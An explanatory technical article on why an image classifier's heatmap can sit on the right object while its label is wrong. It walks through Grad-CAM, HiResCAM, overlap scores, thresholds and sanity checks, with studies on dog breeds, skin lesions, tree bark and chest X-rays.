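# When an image classifier is wrong but its heatmap looks right

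## What a heatmap shows and when it seems to contradict the answer

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an overlay that scores each part of the picture by its importance to that label, usually with the most important parts in red. People use heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on. Sometimes the heatmap for a wrong label covers exactly what a person would have used to label the picture, although people usually expect it to be misplaced.

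Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a Siberian husky and outputs "malamute", while the heatmap covers the dog's face. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test classifiers, has separate classes for the malamute, the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) puts all three in one "husky" group. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports that classifiers got only 50.8% of Eskimo dogs and 46.3% of Siberian huskies right, and describes the choice between the two as seemingly arbitrary. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) extracted the features that most support each class in one ImageNet network. For both malamutes and huskies, they found mostly noses, eyes and ears. On sixty photographs that the network labelled Siberian husky, the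 average probability was 0.377 for husky and 0.203 for malamute. So the evidence for either breed would be in the face, and the network gives malamute a substantial probability on average even when it answers husky.

In a better-known husky example, the explanation exposed the error. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier that output "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. It labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the explanation marked the snow. Radiology departments would like heatmaps to expose errors in the same way. As Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) write in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the practice of putting a heatmap beside each prediction assumes that a reader will notice when the model "looks in the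 wrong place". The malamute's heatmap gives a reader nothing to notice, because it marks the face, which a dog breeder would also use to identify the breed.

In the puzzling case, then, the predicted class is wrong but the heatmap lies on the features a person would use to get it right. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) named such cases confusers. It compared heatmaps with the ground-truth region, the part of the image that human annotators marked as the labelled object, and defined a confuser as a wrong prediction where the two closely match. In one example, ImageNet labels a truck clearing snow "snowplow", but the network labelled it "pickup".

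### From pixels to a label

Most work on heatmaps uses convolutional networks, which pass the picture through a long series of layers. Each layer contains many feature detectors, or channels, and each channel produces a grid of numbers called activations, which are high where its feature is present and low or zero elsewhere. Early channels respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to things like fur or a pointed ear. The grids also get coarser in later layers. In the chest X-ray network of Chapagai and colleagues, a picture of 320 by 320 pixels ends up as 1,024 channels, each with a grid of 10 by 10 cells, so one cell stands for a square about 32 pixels wide.

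That network then averages each channel over its grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers. For every class it multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the class's logit, the raw score before any conversion to a probability. In an ImageNet classifier the last step is the softmax function, which turns all the logits together into probabilities that sum to one:

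$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit. (The X-ray network differs at this point. A patient can have several findings at once, so each logit becomes a probability of its own and the findings do not compete.)

Suppose the husky photograph produces a logit of 6.4 for malamute, 6.0 for Siberian husky and 5.0 for Eskimo dog, with every other class far below. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, so the output is "malamute". The husky logit is also high, and the output would have been "Siberian husky" if the malamute logit had been 5.9. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between logits matter for the label.

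### How a method turns one logit into a map

A heatmap method takes three inputs: an image, a model and a target class, which is the class whose score the map is to explain. It returns a grid of importance scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed what became one of the most widely used methods. It has two formulas. The first gives every channel a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

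The second combines the channels into a map:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $y^c$ is the logit of the target class, before softmax.
- $A^k$ is the activation grid of channel $k$ in the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one, and $A_{ij}^k$ is its value in row $i$ and column $j$. The last layer is the usual choice because its channels respond to whole object parts and still keep a rough record of where those parts are.
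- $\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ is the gradient: how fast the target logit rises as that one activation increases.
- $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, so $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient over the whole channel. A positive weight means that more of this feature raises the target logit, and a negative weight means that more of it lowers the logit.
- The sum over $k$ adds up all the channels, each multiplied by its weight, cell by cell.
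- ReLU replaces every negative total with zero and leaves the positive ones alone.

Software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and lays it over the photograph. Because of the rescaling, the brightest spot is equally bright whether the logit behind it is large or small. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents Grad-CAM in essentially these steps.

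Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU step to keep only features with a positive influence on the target class, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they removed the step, the error in locating the labelled object on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that dropping negative values puts the colour on the object, but not evidence about what determined the label. The discarded values may include the features that counted against the true class.

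Some networks, including the X-ray network, average their channels and then apply a single layer of weights. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in these networks the map before ReLU, summed over all its cells, is proportional to the logit minus its bias. The map therefore shows how the logit, apart from the bias, is distributed over the image. Since a strong malamute map and a high malamute logit reflect the same calculation, the map is not independent evidence for the score.

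Other methods calculate importance differently. The plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is the derivative of the target logit with respect to each pixel, so it marks pixels where a small change would move the score a lot. Its maps tend to be noisy, and it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of blends between the picture and a reference image, such as a plain grey one. It multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the reference, and the results add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the logit, using fixed rules to divide each unit's share of it among the units that fed into that unit, until every pixel has a share. Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers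 a patch of the picture, runs the classifier again, records how far the target score falls, and then moves the patch along. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

In all of these methods the user picks the target class, and that choice can completely change which part of the image the map highlights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a test on a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, in which a network recognised two ImageNet classes with similar confidence. The researchers ran their method twice, changing only the target class, and the two maps highlighted visibly different parts of the scene. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar result with a network that answers questions about pictures. When the question was the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower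 part for the target "red" and the yellow cap for the target "yellow".

### The wrong class that won and the true class that lost

A report that "the heatmap is on the dog's face" is incomplete without the target class, because two different situations fit that description.

In one of them the target is malamute, the network's wrong prediction, so the map marks the parts of the picture that raised the malamute logit. These lie on the face, which is unsurprising because a husky's face resembles a malamute's. Chapagai and colleagues make the same point about chest X-rays, where strong evidence for a finding produces a confident false alarm, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the finding is real. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives another example, a photograph of an octopus that the network VGG-16 labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. The map for "eel" from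 SmoothGrad, a method that averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the picture, falls mostly on the octopus. The Grad-CAM map for the same picture is messy, so whether a case looks puzzling can depend on the method. We still need to explain which features of the animal the network treated as evidence for the wrong class.

In the other situation, the target is Siberian husky, the true class. A map on the face means that the network found evidence for the right answer, but not enough. In the invented numbers above, the husky logit was 6.0 and the predicted class's was 6.4. The husky map contains no information about the 6.4. Selvaraju and colleagues produced an extreme example by altering a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was almost certain it showed an airliner, while the maps for cat and dog stayed on the animals. To explain this kind of error, one has to find out what raised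 the predicted class's score or lowered the true class's.

Readers see both kinds of map, often without a caption to tell them apart. Software for monitoring a classifier usually explains the predicted class, because nobody knows the true one yet. Research papers have often explained the true class instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticised demonstrating a method only on the correct label. The paper shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, though someone who saw only the husky map would think it explained the classification.

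### An early look at both maps

An early analysis in the Grad-CAM paper avoided this fault. Selvaraju and colleagues collected pictures that VGG-16, then a standard ImageNet network, had misclassified. For each picture, they drew one map for the correct class and one for the predicted class, using Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level one. Some of the mistakes came from ambiguities in ImageNet itself. Others looked baffling until the map for the predicted class showed something in the picture that could pass for that class. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

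Drawing both maps is still a sensible first step, but the paper gives little evidence that the finding holds generally. VGG-16 misclassified about 30% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 15,000. The paper shows four of them and doesn't report how many others had equally reasonable explanations, and "reasonable" was the researchers' own impression. The *Saliency Maps* chapter also notes that Guided Grad-CAM later failed a test of whether maps depend on the model, though plain Grad-CAM passed. The comparison also works only if the two maps differ. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps for different labels on the same image can look alike even when the labels are unrelated, as in Rudin's flute example. This would presumably happen more often with similar labels, such as husky and malamute.

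### From the right place to the right reasons

*Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". A person who looks at the right thing usually has some idea of what they are seeing, so this common way of talking about heatmaps encourages readers to infer that a model that looks in the right place must also be reasoning correctly. They may then treat a wrong prediction beside a good heatmap as a near miss, or perhaps as the annotator's mistake.

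Rudin objects that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two pictures of Shih-Tzus that a network labelled "English foxhound". In one, a toy accounts for much of the network's response. In the other, the response is on the dogs, as it should be, but without clear emphasis on the face and coat, which would distinguish a Shih-Tzu from similar breeds.

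The X-ray study tested whether a map's focus on the chest helps tell correct alarms from false ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on a scale where 1 means no concentration. For their convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites, for both correct and false alarms. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the measure separated the two no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did somewhat better on images from Hanoi, at 0.618, but still worse than the model's own confidence. The chest is a large area, though, and a map focused on the exact lesion might be a better sign of a correct answer than one that only falls within the chest.

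## Finding errors whose heatmap lies on the right object, and ruling out bad labels

Scrolling through a classifier's mistakes will turn up a few with convincing heatmaps, but gives no idea how typical they are. With Shared Interest, Boggust and colleagues made it possible to sort a whole test set by measured overlap instead. The method compares two regions of each picture. $G$ is the ground-truth region, and $S$ is the salient region, meaning the parts that the heatmap scores as most important. Three scores describe how far the two coincide:

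$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels or cells in a region. IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it reaches 1 only if they are identical. Ground-truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the annotated object that the heatmap marks. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the heatmap's region that falls on the annotated object.

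In a picture divided into 100 cells, for example, annotators might mark 40 cells as the object and the heatmap might mark 36, with 32 cells in both regions. Together the regions cover 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 cells, so IoU is 32/44, or 0.73. GTC is 32/40, or 0.80, and SC is 32/36, or 0.89.

For comparison, a map that marked 36 cells at random would hit about 14 of the object's 40 cells, for an IoU of about 0.23 and an SC of 0.40. The real map scores much higher. But if the object filled 90 of the 100 cells, a random map would have an SC of about 0.90, so a high SC means little when the object fills most of the frame.

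### Eight patterns, two of them puzzling

Boggust and colleagues applied the scores to photographs and beer reviews and found eight recurring patterns, four for correct predictions and four for wrong ones. The examples here come from their ImageNet photographs.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | correct | high IoU | a trailer truck, with almost the whole truck marked |
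| Sufficient subset | correct | high SC, low GTC | a tractor, with only the tyre marked |
| Sufficient context | correct | low IoU | a snowmobile, with the rider's helmet marked |
| Context dependent | correct | high GTC, low SC | a streetcar, with the tracks marked as well |
| Confuser | wrong | high IoU | a moped labelled as a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | wrong | high SC, low GTC | a shopping cart labelled as a whippet |
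| Distractor | wrong | low IoU | a moped labelled as a church |
| Context confusion | wrong | high GTC, low SC | a trailer truck labelled as a harvester, with the field marked as well |

The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, and $G$ was the bounding box annotators had drawn around the object. For $S$, Boggust and colleagues used LIME, which divides the picture into fragments, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the changes in the score. They kept the five fragments that most raised the score of the predicted class, so when the classifier is wrong, $S$ contains only evidence for the wrong answer.

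In a confuser, the map covers most of the object and little else. If the map is faithful, the error is less likely to come from a background shortcut, such as snow behind a dog. But the overlap doesn't help tell similar classes apart, because several dog breeds can each have a well-placed map on the same dog. In another demonstration, Boggust and colleagues marked the face and body of a dog that ImageNet labels "otterhound", then searched all 1,000 classes for those whose maps best matched the marked region. The top three were all dog breeds, but none was otterhound.

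The husky from the previous section would probably belong to the insufficient subset, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the box around the dog covers 60 cells and the malamute map marks 15 cells on its face. SC is 1, but GTC and IoU are 0.25. A search for high IoU would miss this picture, even though a person would also look at the face to tell the breed. Boggust and colleagues take low GTC in an error as a sign that the model relies too heavily on a few features. But they acknowledge that a person may need only the face to recognise a dog, in which case GTC is low because the annotation covers more of the dog than necessary.

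A box can also make a misplaced map look well placed. The shopping cart in the table had two whippets sitting in it, and the map covered their faces. The dogs were inside the cart's box, so their faces counted as part of the cart, and SC was high. An outline of the cart would have excluded the dogs.

### How the threshold changes the result

Most heatmaps give every cell a number, so somebody has to choose how high the number must be for a cell to count as salient. In the example with 40 annotated cells, three thresholds applied to the same map might give these results:

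| Threshold | Salient cells | Shared cells | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 36 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Strict | 12 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If the prediction is wrong, this case counts as context confusion under the loose threshold, a confuser under the middle one, and an insufficient subset under the strict one. The network and the map are the same in all three rows.

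Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, measured how the threshold affects overlap, using photographs of skin lesions on which dermatologists had marked the visual features that suggest cancer. They tried eleven thresholds from 0 to 1 on one Grad-CAM map of a melanoma. IoU was 0.064 at 0, where the whole picture counts as salient, rose to 0.243 at 0.6, and fell to zero at 1. The usual threshold of 0.5 did nearly as well, at 0.242. But over the whole collection, the threshold with the highest average overlap ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the feature and the network.

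If the threshold keeps a fixed share of the picture, such as the top 25% of cells, a small object can never have a high SC, and an object that fills most of the frame can never have a high GTC. When objects vary in size, Boggust and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the map's values. For plain gradients, they used one standard deviation above the map's mean. They also found that methods that highlight smooth, continuous patches, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods that mark scattered pixels. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same method and thresholding rule.

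A search for the puzzling errors could follow these steps:

1. Choose the heatmap method and the thresholding rule before looking at any errors.
2. Draw the map for the predicted class on every test picture, including the correct ones, and calculate the three scores.
3. Decide what counts as "high" from the correct predictions, for example their median IoU.
4. Collect the errors with high IoU, and separately those with high SC and low GTC.
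5. Repeat the search with a looser and a stricter threshold. The errors that appear every time are the safest to study.

The search needs annotated regions, which few datasets outside research have. Boggust and colleagues suggest annotating a few pictures by hand when nothing better exists. A test set with 88 errors would need 88 outlines, plus a similar number for correct predictions.

### Checking the label first

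It helps to check that the network was wrong before asking why. The main photographic example of a confuser in the Shared Interest paper is a picture that ImageNet labels "moped" and the network labelled "motor scooter". The heatmap covers the vehicle. Boggust and colleagues treat this as an ambiguous label, a known problem with ImageNet, and they expect confusers in general to help people find imprecise labels. If both names fit the vehicle, the heatmap and the answer are both reasonable, and the network has no error to diagnose.

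Other pictures contain several objects but have only one label. The network correctly named the whippets in the shopping cart and, in the distractor example, the church behind the moped. The dogs lay inside the cart's box and the church lay outside the moped's, so this kind of label fault can occur with either a well-placed or a badly placed heatmap.

Some labels divide a gradual difference, such as hair color, into separate classes. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities as bald or as having black, blond, brown or gray hair. They clustered the network's activations at several layers, then grouped the photographs that passed through the same sequence of clusters. One group contained eight photographs that the network had classified as blond, four of them wrongly according to the dataset. All eight showed very light brown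 hair in much the same style, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler suspected either faulty labels or real ambiguity. In another group, five men labelled "black hair" looked just like the men in that group labelled "brown hair".

A useful check is to compare the error with pictures that the network correctly put in the same class. If nobody can see a relevant difference, the label is suspect, but this isn't conclusive. One misclassified man in a gray-hair group also matched his neighbours, yet Kroeger and Bindschaedler concluded that his suit and the shade of his hair had probably misled the network, not that his label was wrong.

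A stronger check is to ask someone who knows the classes to label the picture without seeing the heatmap, the dataset's label or the classifier's. They should be able to give more than one label, or to say they can't tell from the picture. For the husky, the labeler would need to know sled dogs well. If the expert confidently gives the dataset's label, the error is real. If the expert can't decide, the photograph may not contain enough information, and a better network might not help.

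The Shared Interest paper shows that some of its confusers had faulty labels but doesn't report how many, so readers can't use it to estimate the odds that a particular confuser is due to a faulty label.

### Tree bark, where experts checked the labels

In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah describe errors that faulty labels are unlikely to explain. They photographed the bark of 20 tree species in Bangladesh and trained a small network to name the species. They identified each tree in the field from its leaves, fruit and flowers as well as its bark, and an agroforestry specialist verified the identifications. They then labelled each photograph with its tree's species.

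In the run that Ali and colleagues analysed in detail, the network misclassified 88 of 2,149 test images. For misclassified photographs, they drew Grad-CAM maps for both the true and the predicted species, and they report that both maps fell on the same patch of bark. They conclude that the network found the right region but assigned it to the wrong species.

The network's probabilities fit this account. Averaged over the 88 errors, it gave the wrong species a probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20, and in 22 of the errors it gave the true species more than 0.30. The true species was the top answer for 95.91% of all test images and among the top two for 98.88%, so it came second in about 64 of the 88 errors. In most of the errors, then, the network had found a good deal of evidence for the right answer.

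The mistakes were also concentrated in pairs of similar species. The network mistook 10 of the 104 lychee test photographs for the mast tree, the largest share for any pair. Both species develop smooth, dark grey-brown bark that may show few distinguishing marks at close range. Accuracy did not rise with the number of training pictures. The network recognised every test photograph of the coast she-oak, which had the fewest photographs overall (249), but missed a quarter of those of lychee, which had 687.

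The claim about the maps has much weaker support than the numbers reported with it, because it rests on a figure with example photographs. Ali and colleagues don't report the overlap between the two maps for all 88 errors. They also took the photographs 20 to 60 centimetres from the trunk and discarded those in which background dominated, so most of each picture is bark and even a random map would mostly fall on it. The maps have only 7 by 7 cells, which is too coarse to separate one fissure from the next, so two maps could mark the same cell because of different details inside it. The *CASE* study also found that Grad-CAM maps for different classes can look alike.

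Another limit is that the network had trained on other photographs of the same trees, so its errors on unfamiliar trees may be different. The bark study is a plausible example of the pattern, but we would need overlap scores and a comparison with chance to show that it holds for most of the 88.

### Errors whose maps move away

In other studies, the maps for at least some errors fell outside the relevant features. Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomly picked two validation photographs that their hair classifier got right and two that it got wrong, and drew maps for each with four methods. The maps generally marked the hair in the correctly classified photographs, but all four methods mostly marked the eyes, nose and mouth in the misclassified ones. Those maps would give a reader good reason to doubt the answers. But four photographs can show only that this happens, and getting similar results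 from four methods on the same photographs doesn't make the sample larger.

Nunnari and colleagues had far more data. They trained two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, to classify skin lesions, and tested the maps on 1,963 photographs of melanomas and ordinary moles. For each one they drew the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and measured its IoU with the features that dermatologists had marked. These are the averages, with the number of photographs in brackets:

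| Network and true class | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, melanoma | 0.135 (279) | 0.086 (158) |
| VGG16, mole | 0.134 (1,165) | 0.143 (361) |
| ResNet-50, melanoma | 0.114 (314) | 0.132 (123) |
| ResNet-50, mole | 0.144 (1,259) | 0.127 (267) |

Overlap drops clearly only for the melanomas that VGG16 missed. For moles, VGG16's maps overlapped slightly better when it was wrong. Nunnari and colleagues found no significant difference for ResNet-50. They suggest that finer maps may be better at exposing errors, since VGG16's maps had 24 by 24 cells and ResNet-50's had 8 by 8. But they tested only one network at each resolution, so another difference between the networks could equally be the cause. Some of the significance tests also warrant caution, because the test statistic for ResNet-50's melanomas is larger than is possible for groups of those sizes.

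The drop in overlap for VGG16 is real, but it would be a poor way to detect errors. The published test statistic implies that a correctly classified melanoma has a higher overlap than a missed one in about 65% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. One missed melanoma had an IoU of 0.495, far above the average for correct predictions. The drop also occurred on melanomas that the network had called something else, so a doctor would see it alongside an answer such as "mole". Nunnari and colleagues instead imagine a doctor who is told "melanoma" and becomes suspicious because the map is in an odd place.

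The shape of a heatmap might also help reveal errors. Fernandez, Guzmán-Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry in Explainable AI*, compared maps of right and wrong predictions from five networks on nine types of skin lesion. The transformers among them, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, produced more concentrated maps when the prediction was correct, and the difference was highly significant. In convolutional networks the differences were weaker and less consistent. However, this measure doesn't take location into account, so a map concentrated on healthy skin would score well, as would one concentrated on a husky's face under the label "malamute".

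### When the cause of an error has no place of its own

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), a study of chest X-rays, suggests why heatmaps expose some errors and miss others. It began with artificial pictures whose class depended on whether they contained one or two crosses. During training, the position of a small marker in a bottom corner indicated the correct class, but in the test pictures it indicated the wrong one. An ordinary network learned to use the marker and got the test pictures wrong, and its maps highlighted the marker. Several training methods that made the network ignore everything outside the crosses improved both the maps and the accuracy.

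On real X-rays this link disappeared. For a pneumonia detection task, Viviano and colleagues took 90% of the training images with pneumonia from one of two X-ray views, and reversed the pattern in the test set. The ordinary network scored 0.20, where 0.5 is chance. They also trained networks to respond in the same way to an X-ray and to a copy with the pixels outside the expert's region shuffled. This raised the score to 0.68, but the average IoU between the maps and the experts' regions fell from 0.05 to 0.02. In a second task, detecting an enlarged heart, a similar method raised the average IoU from 0.33 to 0.58 but the score only from 0.70 to 0.73.

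Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of a model's poor performance may not always have a specific location in the image. The marker was in the corner, so a heatmap could reveal it. But a difference in contrast or texture between two kinds of X-ray can extend across the whole chest, including the part a doctor would examine. The husky's face is a similar case because it contains the evidence for both breeds.

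This evidence is indirect because the study compares whole models rather than one model's correct predictions with its errors. Viviano and colleagues used small samples and deliberately large differences between training and test data, and they ask for more tests before anyone draws strong conclusions. Chapagai and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between correct and false alarms, and found little difference in how much the maps focused on the chest.

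### How common the pattern is

None of these studies reports how many errors have a well-placed map. Boggust and colleagues give examples of each pattern but no totals, and the bark study also gives only examples. The closest evidence comes from the skin-lesion averages, where the maps of errors overlapped the marked features about as well as the maps of correct predictions did in three of the four comparisons. This suggests that well-placed maps are not rare among those networks' errors, but the averages could combine very good and very bad maps. Overlap was low even for correct predictions, so few maps in either group would count as a close match.

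The share of errors with well-placed heatmaps probably varies a great deal between datasets. It is probably higher when the classes look alike, as with tree bark and dog breeds, and when the object fills most of the picture. Anyone with annotated regions can estimate it for their own classifier by counting the errors whose IoU is above the median for correct predictions. If heatmaps were placed equally well for errors and correct predictions, about half the errors would be above that median. For VGG16, the share would probably be well below half for missed melanomas and close to half for misclassified moles.

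## Checking whether the heatmap reflects the model or only the image

The overlap scores in the previous section don't test whether the heatmap reflects the model. A heatmap can highlight the right object even when that object had little effect on the network's answer, so the map needs checking before anyone tries to explain the error. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network classified it as an "airliner".

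Selvaraju and colleagues started with a photograph showing a boxer dog, for which the network gave the label "boxer" a probability of 0.40. They then made the image adversarial by changing its pixels in a way calculated to mislead the network but too slight for a person to notice. The probability of "airliner" rose above 0.9999, and that of "boxer" fell to about $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

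That makes sense if the map is meant to find the dog, but a map for "boxer" explains only the boxer logit, not why the model predicted "airliner". The two probabilities imply that the airliner logit was about 46 higher than the boxer logit. The boxer logit may have been as high as before, with the airliner logit far above it, or it may have fallen sharply. After rescaling, the dog could look equally bright in either case. A map for "airliner" would have been more relevant to the error, but Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps only for the two animals.

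The result also depends on how the attacker alters the picture. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tried two attacks on a network that classified very small photographs. The Grad-CAM map for the true class barely changed when the attack altered a few pixels strongly, but it was badly distorted when the attack altered all the pixels slightly. In the second case, the map for the wrong class also resembled the true class's map on the original picture. So an attack can produce a wrong answer along with a well-placed map for that answer. However, Kotyan and Vargas judged only a handful of pictures by eye, and their formula uses the class's probability where Grad-CAM uses its logit, so this was not an exact repeat of the airliner test.

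### Maps that follow the picture

A heatmap may also highlight an object simply because the object stands out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. For some heatmap methods, the two looked strikingly similar.

Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a network that has a single convolutional layer followed by ReLU. The gradient at a pixel there depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across an even patch of sky but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the network's weights are random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

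Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how much a map depends on the picture and how much on what the network learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and prepared three versions of the collection:

- **Informative watermark:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top, so the watermark was a clue to the answer.
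- **Uninformative watermark:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- **No watermark:** none of the photographs had it.

Clark and colleagues trained networks on each version, then tested all of them on the same photographs with and without the watermark. They drew maps with five methods: integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, deconvolution (a gradient method that passes back only positive values) and Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients). For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the area received no special emphasis.

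The networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it. They scored 0.92 at telling dogs from cats, where 0.5 is chance, on test photographs with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The heatmaps barely reflected this reliance, giving the watermark only slightly more importance for these networks than for those trained with an uninformative watermark. Whether the watermark was informative in training accounted for 2% to 3% of the variance in importance, depending on the method, while whether it was present in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67%. Typical importance was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained.

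A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to use it as a clue. The maps did still depend somewhat on the network. When all three kinds of training were compared, the kind of training accounted for 8% to 31% of the variance, and the maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without it. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had the watermark. The watermark evidently affected their output, so a faithful map should have highlighted it to some extent. A network can also use an uninformative watermark, for example by subtracting it from the fur underneath.

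Clark and colleagues rejected both explanations as the main cause, because the watermark's importance was high after every kind of training. They got a result that is harder to explain away when they repeated the study with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark than without it, although the pictures would look the same to a person.

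The study covers one type of convolutional network on a two-class task and didn't include Grad-CAM. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute value of every importance score, so the maps had no target class and didn't separate evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. The finding is still a good reason for caution with the misclassified husky. Its dark eyes and nose stand out against pale fur, and these methods might mark those features whether or not they determined the label.

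### How Grad-CAM can mark areas the network ignored

Grad-CAM has a weakness of its own. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced it to the step that averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. Some networks have a separate weight for every cell of a channel. Such a network might count a feature in the upper half of the picture and ignore the same feature in the lower half, and averaging erases the difference. Draelos and Carin's own method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead:

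$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the Grad-CAM formula. Suppose a channel has only two cells, and the network ignores the lower one:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

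If the network applies one layer of weights to these cells, the HiResCAM column also shows how much each cell added to the logit. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, which is 2. It therefore gives the lower cell three times the importance of the upper one, although the lower cell added nothing. If the lower gradient were −1, the lower cell would reduce the logit by 6, but Grad-CAM would still show it as stronger positive evidence, scoring it 9 and the upper cell 3.

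Whether this matters depends on how the network ends:

- Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each channel before the final layer of weights, like the chest X-ray network. All the cells in a channel then have the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer.
- Some networks apply one layer of weights directly to the cells, without averaging. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell adds to the logit in these networks. Grad-CAM may not.
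- VGG-16 and similar networks have several layers of weights after the last convolutional one. The proof doesn't cover them for either method.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a network that could not use part of the picture. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the last grid's 14 rows to the rest of the network. Each cell draws on a patch of the picture much larger than its own square, so the other five rows still carried information from most of the picture. Only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this change.

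Each test picture had two objects of the same class, one of them in the unused strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much of a map lay in the strip by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values there and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A faithful map should score 0, and a map spread evenly over the picture would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on pictures made from pairs of ImageNet photographs and 0.22 on computer-generated ones. HiResCAM scored 0 on both, because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero.

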